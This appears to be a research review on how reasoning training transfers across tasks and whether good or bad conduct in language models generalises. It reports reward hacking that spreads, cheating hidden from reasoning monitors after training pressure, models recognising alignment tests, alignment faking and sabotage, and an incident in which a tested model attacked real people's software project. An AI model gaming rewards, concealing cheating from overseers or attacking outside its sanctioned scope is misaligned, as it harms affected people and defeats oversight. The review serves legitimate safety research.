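The Transferability Index expresses a model's gain on other tasks as a percentage of its gain on mathematics. A model that gains 50% on mathematics and 10% on other tasks has an index of 20, and a negative index means that it became worse on the other tasks. The team that introduced the index evaluated more than 20 released models, then trained two versions of the pretrained Qwen3-14B-Base on maths problems. One used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on traces written by the larger Qwen3-32B, and the other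 used reinforcement learning (GRPO) with a reward for correct answers. On other reasoning tasks, the index was 68.6 for SFT and 79.6 for reinforcement learning. On tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, it was −41.2 for SFT and +29.3 for reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning has a clear lead only in the second group. The published benchmark scores for other reasoning tasks actually give indices of about 86 for SFT and 84 for reinforcement learning. Both depend heavily on ACPBench, a planning test on which the base model scored only 10.7%, so a score of 65% counts as a gain of more than 500%. Without ACPBench, the indices would be about 0 for SFT and 15 for reinforcement learning. A single benchmark on which the base model did badly can therefore greatly change an index built on relative gains. Reporting the changes in percentage points as well would make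 this effect visible.

The main challenge came from Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They also trained Qwen3-14B-Base on maths traces written by Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, mathematics improved a lot, while other skills improved little or became worse, much as Huan and colleagues had found. Ren and colleagues then continued for eight passes. On several benchmarks outside mathematics, accuracy first fell, then recovered and finally rose above the base model's level. These are the scores before and after SFT in the two studies:

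| Benchmark | Huan and colleagues | Ren and colleagues, eight passes |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% → 21.9% | 37.5% → 55.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% → 42.3% | 64.2% → 68.9% |
| HaluEval (recognising false statements) | 35.7% → 2.3% | 54.7% → 72.8% |

Longer training alone was not enough. Training the same base model on short human-written solutions of mixed quality lowered its LiveCodeBench score to 20.4%. Training a much smaller base model, with 1.7 billion parameters, on correct traces brought little or no gain on any benchmark. But training the 14-billion-parameter model on traces from the number game Countdown raised its score on graduate-level science questions from 44.1% to 53.0%. Countdown involves no science, so the model must have learned something more general, perhaps to check its work and abandon attempts that fail.

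Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that earlier comparisons gave supervised fine-tuning (SFT) too little data. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with reinforcement learning, it generated eight responses per problem, whereas SFT normally uses one. SFT on one correct response per problem transferred less well to general reasoning tasks than reinforcement learning did. With as many responses as in reinforcement learning, about 138,000 including wrong ones, SFT transferred about as well. It did better still when 90% of the responses came from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B.

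Hou and colleagues also used an LLM judge to label the methods in the training solutions, and found 138, most of them rare. Larger datasets contained more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used these rare methods more often on general reasoning tasks. This suggests that more data helped by showing the model more ways to solve a problem, though the larger datasets also differed in other ways.

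*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that poor transfer after SFT may come from unfavourable training conditions. But these results don't show that imitation could replace reinforcement learning, because Qwen3-32B had been through reinforcement learning, and so had the model that wrote most of the best dataset used by Hou and colleagues. The SFT models may have copied methods that reinforcement learning had first made common.

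Some recent evidence still favours reinforcement learning. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning and SFT to train models on questions about what one character believes, then tested them on questions about what one character thinks another believes. On the first kind, reinforcement learning scored 95% and SFT 93%. On the second, reinforcement learning scored 74%, 9 points more than SFT. Since accuracy on the familiar questions was so similar, a general difference in ability is unlikely to explain this gap.

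### Differences in base model, subject and baseline

The same reinforcement learning algorithm can produce different results depending on the base model and the subject. Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* that GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B by 31.2 points on MATH-500 but only 5.2 points on PharmDB, a medical dataset. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 1.4 points on MATH-500 and 16.7 points on PharmDB.

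Their theory gives one reason. If the base model answers a question correctly with probability Q, the best possible model under a KL penalty of strength β does so with probability

Qa / (1 − Q + Qa), where a = e^(1/β)

For a = 10, a success rate of 1% rises to 9%, 24% to 76%, and 95% to 99.5%. The same training therefore helps most with questions that the base model sometimes gets right. A study may find no gain in medicine if its base model seldom succeeds there, even if a study with a different base model finds a large gain.

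The baselines also differ. Huan and colleagues started from a pretrained model that scored 10% on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, so it could improve a lot just by learning to give a usable answer. The small model that Hu and colleagues trained had already had SFT on reasoning traces and had less to gain this way. Liu and colleagues started from a model that could already do WebShop tasks, so their experiment mainly measured how much of that skill the model kept.

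Even before further training, the pretrained Qwen3-14B scored 35.7% on HaluEval in one study and 54.7% in another, so the prompts or the scoring must have differed. Some scores are too low to reflect reasoning. HaluEval questions usually need only a yes or a no, yet one model scored 2.3% after SFT. One of Hou and colleagues' SFT models scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among the ten options would give about 10%. One of the released models tested by Hu and colleagues fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on PubMedQA, which has three possible answers. In such cases, the model probably failed to finish or gave its answer in a format the scoring program couldn't parse. Researchers should count unreadable answers separately, because a model that has lost only the expected answer format may still reason as well as before.

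## Testing whether good and bad conduct carries over

A program can check a maths answer against a key, but no key lists the honest or considerate reply to every request, so researchers who want to test whether such conduct carries over to new situations first have to write down what counts as good conduct in each one. The OpenAI study *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who is writing a blog post about turmeric for Crohn's disease and can't find a clinical trial that the model cited earlier. A good reply has to retract the claim about the trial, invent no new citations, separate the evidence on Crohn's from that on ulcerative colitis, and offer only claims that the user can check.

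Such criteria involve judgment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes questions that offer a model more resources or influence than its task needs, and counts only a clear refusal as good conduct. Accepting hedged replies as well would give the same model a better score. Comparing two models under the same criteria is therefore more informative than either model's score alone.

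### Emergent misalignment

*A Calibrated Instrument* recounts the original experiment on emergent misalignment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model only to write insecure code, and the model then answered unrelated questions by saying that AI should enslave humanity. The same code had little effect when the training examples presented it as educational. One explanation is that a pretrained model can imitate many kinds of character, and that training on unexplained harm makes a malicious one more likely in every conversation. The effect can be small. Across nine open models fine-tuned on insecure code, another researcher found misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, compared with 0.07% without the fine-tuning. Activation measurements by Li, Dai and colleagues suggest that the effect also tends to fade with distance from the training data.

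### Rewarding good conduct in 5% of the data

Jagadeesh and colleagues asked whether good conduct can spread in the same way. They had a language model write conversations that each combined one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness or openness to correction, with one of 12 subjects, such as law or engineering. They then trained two models by reinforcement learning from the same starting point and with the same amount of compute. The baseline model trained only on standard data, while the other trained on a mix of 95% standard data and 5% new conversations. In further runs, the team either excluded health and science conversations from the 5% or used only health conversations.

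The tests below run roughly from the closest to the training data to the most distant:

| Contents of the 5% | Test | Result compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | New conversations of the same kind, covering seven traits | Average score of 60.7% instead of 40.6% |
| All subjects | 53 independently built evaluations with other formats and graders | Higher on 44, with an average gain of 9.1 points |
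| All except health and science | Health and mental-health evaluations | Gains across 10 evaluations |
| Health only | 19 evaluations of conduct outside health | Higher on 17, with an average gain of 11.3 points |

The average gains in different rows aren't comparable, because the evaluations differ. Of the 53 evaluations in the second row, 30 showed a significant improvement after correction for multiple comparisons, and three showed a significant decline. In the health-only run, the score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. The score on a general test of misalignment improved from 84.0% to 87.7%, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.27).

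Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten evaluations, whereas the model rewarded for the traits improved on seven, so the conversations alone can't explain the gains.

A model can also score well on such tests by refusing more requests. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. But when the team kept only the questions that neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

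Sixteen of the 53 evaluations use data from real use of OpenAI's products. The trained model did better on 14 of them, but its average gain across all 16 was only 3.6 points. The average for the other 37 must have been about 11.5 points. The difference may arise because bad conduct is rarer in ordinary requests, which leaves less room for improvement, or because the model behaves especially well when a prompt looks like a test.

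The improvement also partly survived attempts to undo it. On health questions, an instruction to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the baseline's score from 39.5% to 14.4%, while the trained model's score fell from 45.5% to 33.6%. Later fine-tuning on bad medical advice also had less effect on the trained model than on a model without reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

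### OpenAI as developer and examiner

OpenAI chose the traits, created the training data, trained the models and built many of the evaluations. The same ideas about good conduct may have shaped both the training criteria and the company's internal graders, so the trained model might score well for using a style that those graders reward. Training a model to be truthful in medical conversations also trains much of what a deception test measures, even if the test covers a different subject. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept this overlap and see it as part of their hypothesis that a few underlying tendencies shape much of a model's conduct.

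The health experiment did not test a pure prediction either, because OpenAI had already noticed that models trained on a lot of health data did especially well on alignment tests. Its surprise at how far health training carried over partly inspired the study.

Conduct alone does not easily explain why the trained model scored 30.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, compared with 23.4% for the baseline, despite receiving slightly less of the standard training. Perhaps a model that cheats less during training learns more about programming. But two training runs can also differ by chance, and the study's error bars cover only variation between samples. Four runs of each kind would allow the permutation test described earlier. It would also help if an outside group chose the evaluations in advance and graded the replies without knowing which model wrote them.

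### Cheating that spread mainly to more cheating

Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way its designers did not intend, such as passing a program's tests without solving the problem. To find out how far the habit spreads, researchers trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, on varied programming tasks that allowed cheating. They used only reinforcement learning and did not tell the models beforehand how to cheat.

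Both models learned to cheat, and they also tried to cheat more often on new tasks with a different structure. The increase was largest when a task resembled the training tasks or its scoring was easy to guess. On other tasks, the models often tried one idea and stopped. The researchers concluded that the models had learned a collection of tricks rather than a general drive to maximise reward.

Broader conduct hardly changed. On six tests of misconduct, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users, both models scored close to zero before and after training, except on one test that Kimi sometimes failed both times. The researchers also tried to provoke emergent misalignment by adding a warning to the training prompts that cheating was evil. The models kept cheating but showed no broader misconduct. Both models did become broadly misaligned after SFT on harmful examples, so they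 are susceptible to emergent misalignment.

Earlier work at Anthropic found the opposite. According to *A Calibrated Instrument*, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a model that had learned to cheat in real coding environments also engaged in sabotage and pretended to be aligned. Before reinforcement learning, the model had studied documents about reward hacks, which may have linked cheating with a bad character. This can't fully explain the result, because the researchers also saw misalignment when they described the hacks only in a prompt. The later runs may also have been too short, and most of their tasks involved programming. Some failed attempts to produce emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning have reportedly gone unpublished, which would make the effect look more reliable than it is.

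A model's cheating can become more harmful without spreading to misconduct in general. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers fine-tuned a model to cheat on tasks where cheating does little harm. Its rate of successful cheating on tasks where cheating does serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%. But the tasks were all synthetic and similar in structure, so the test changed the stakes much more than the type of task.

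These results don't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's. OpenAI rewarded good conduct directly, using detailed criteria, whereas the programming tasks rewarded only a score. A fairer comparison would be to train two copies of one model, devote the same 5% of the data to a single subject, reward honesty in one copy and cheating in the other, and give both the same evaluations.

### Reasoning switched on and off

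A change in conduct can disappear from view when the model reasons before it answers. *A Calibrated Instrument* fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. This was SFT, not reinforcement learning, and the training answers contained no reasoning. The table shows how far the model's rate of good conduct fell on the questions about resources and influence, in percentage points, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice:

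| Harmful share of the training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |

At 75%, a test with reasoning on would have found nothing wrong. Even very little reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate experiment at 75%, the fall was 20.9 points without reasoning and 4.7 points after at most 256 tokens of it. At 90%, the change was visible even with full reasoning, though reasoning still hid about three quarters of it.

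Part of this is a ceiling effect. In the copy trained on correct advice, reasoning raised the rate of good conduct from 87.8% to 96.6%, and near 100% the same change in odds makes a smaller difference in percentage points. With reasoning off, training on 75% harmful data cut the odds of good conduct by a factor of about 5.3. The same cut from 96.6% would give about 84%, a fall of 12 points, but the measured fall was only 1.2 points. Reasoning must therefore have done more than push scores towards 100%.

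Reading the traces would not have revealed the change. At 75%, the reasoning showed good conduct about as often as the answers did, and bad reasoning followed by a good answer occurred in under 2% of replies. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of dots reduced the fall from 22.9 to 14.9 points, so merely having a reasoning phase may help, although the difference is uncertain.

One possible reason is that SFT without reasoning mainly changed how the model answers directly. Fine-tuning another copy on the same answers with reasoning included would test this. RLVR trains a model while it reasons, so its side effects might be easier to see with reasoning on. Testing in both modes is therefore safest, with a copy trained on harmless data for comparison in each. Even training on correct medical advice lowered Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests by 31 percentage points when its reasoning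 was off.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Researchers who look for cheating in reasoning traces rely on the model mentioning it. Training can make such mentions rarer if the reward depends on what the trace contains. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from the training of any production model, in which this happened. Signs of cheating in the model's solutions increased by 26% during training, while words related to cheating became 61% less frequent, according to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

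If the signs of cheating track the number of cases, every 100 cases at the start of training correspond to about 126 at the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Cheating not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Counting only suspicious words would have suggested a large improvement, even though cheating had increased. In this estimate, openly mentioned cheating fell by only about a tenth, so much of the 61% drop must have come from traces that used fewer suspicious words or traces where the model did not cheat.

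Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer an input to the reward. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in the other run. Researchers can find out whether the pressure also affected the cheating itself by scoring actions and text separately in both runs. The amount of cheating would be the same in both if the pressure only taught the model not to mention it, and lower in the run where the reasoning was an input if the pressure also discouraged cheating.

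The risk may vary between model families. Cheng notes that Gemini models follow instructions about the form of their reasoning better than OpenAI's models do on the CoT-Control benchmark. A model with more control over its reasoning might also learn more easily to leave things out of it.

### Recognising a test

A model may behave better in a test than in real use because it recognises the test. OpenAI's metagaming study, by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, measured how often o3's reasoning mentioned that a scenario might be a test of its alignment. During part of o3's reinforcement learning on capabilities, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests, although the training included no alignment tasks. The rate stayed at zero on capability tests. Reasoning about grading and oversight more generally also increased, even in a scenario where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

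Schoen and Nitishinskaya also compared two versions of one prompt. Both told the model that it was being evaluated, but in one a high score would block its deployment, and in the other a low score would. Mentions of being evaluated increased during training only in the version where a high score would block deployment. How often a model mentions a test therefore depends on the incentives in the prompt as well as on whether it recognises the test.

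A fall in reasoning about grading or oversight is equally hard to interpret. In a scenario about falsifying records, such reasoning dropped from 54.9% of samples late in this training to 2.7% in the released o3, and misconduct dropped from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) investigated a case in which a model may have mistaken reality for a test. In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, when the model tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations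 in 9 of 43 runs. It had described the people it targeted as "personas", so one hypothesis was that it attacked them because it thought they were part of the simulation.

To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, went back to the point just before the attack. They edited the model's summary of its work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

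With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 31%). A model's answers about an action can therefore be a poor guide to whether it will take that action.

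Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they had said that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models. The replays were also simulations, which a model may notice during a long task but not while answering a short question. The team excluded GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often.

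The seventh model, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, did not attack, but its reasoning mentioned more often that someone might be testing its alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise the evaluation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even if the model says the situation is simulated. The original incident supports this advice, since Mythos 5 made the same claim about real people.

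Researchers could test whether a newer model behaves better or just recognises tests by comparing realistic and artificial versions of the same prompts. They could take real requests, remove personal details, and add obvious signs of a test to one copy of each, such as an invented company and an easy opportunity to misbehave. They would then run an older and a newer model on both versions in a closed environment and score their conduct. If the newer model behaves better on both versions, its training has probably improved its conduct, but if it improves only on the artificial version, it has more likely learned to recognise tests.

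This comparison works only if the versions differ enough. *A Calibrated Instrument* found no relationship between how much a question looked like a test and how far the model's conduct had drifted on it. But its questions averaged 6 out of 7 for resemblance to a test, so the study provided little evidence about how the model would treat a request that looked real.
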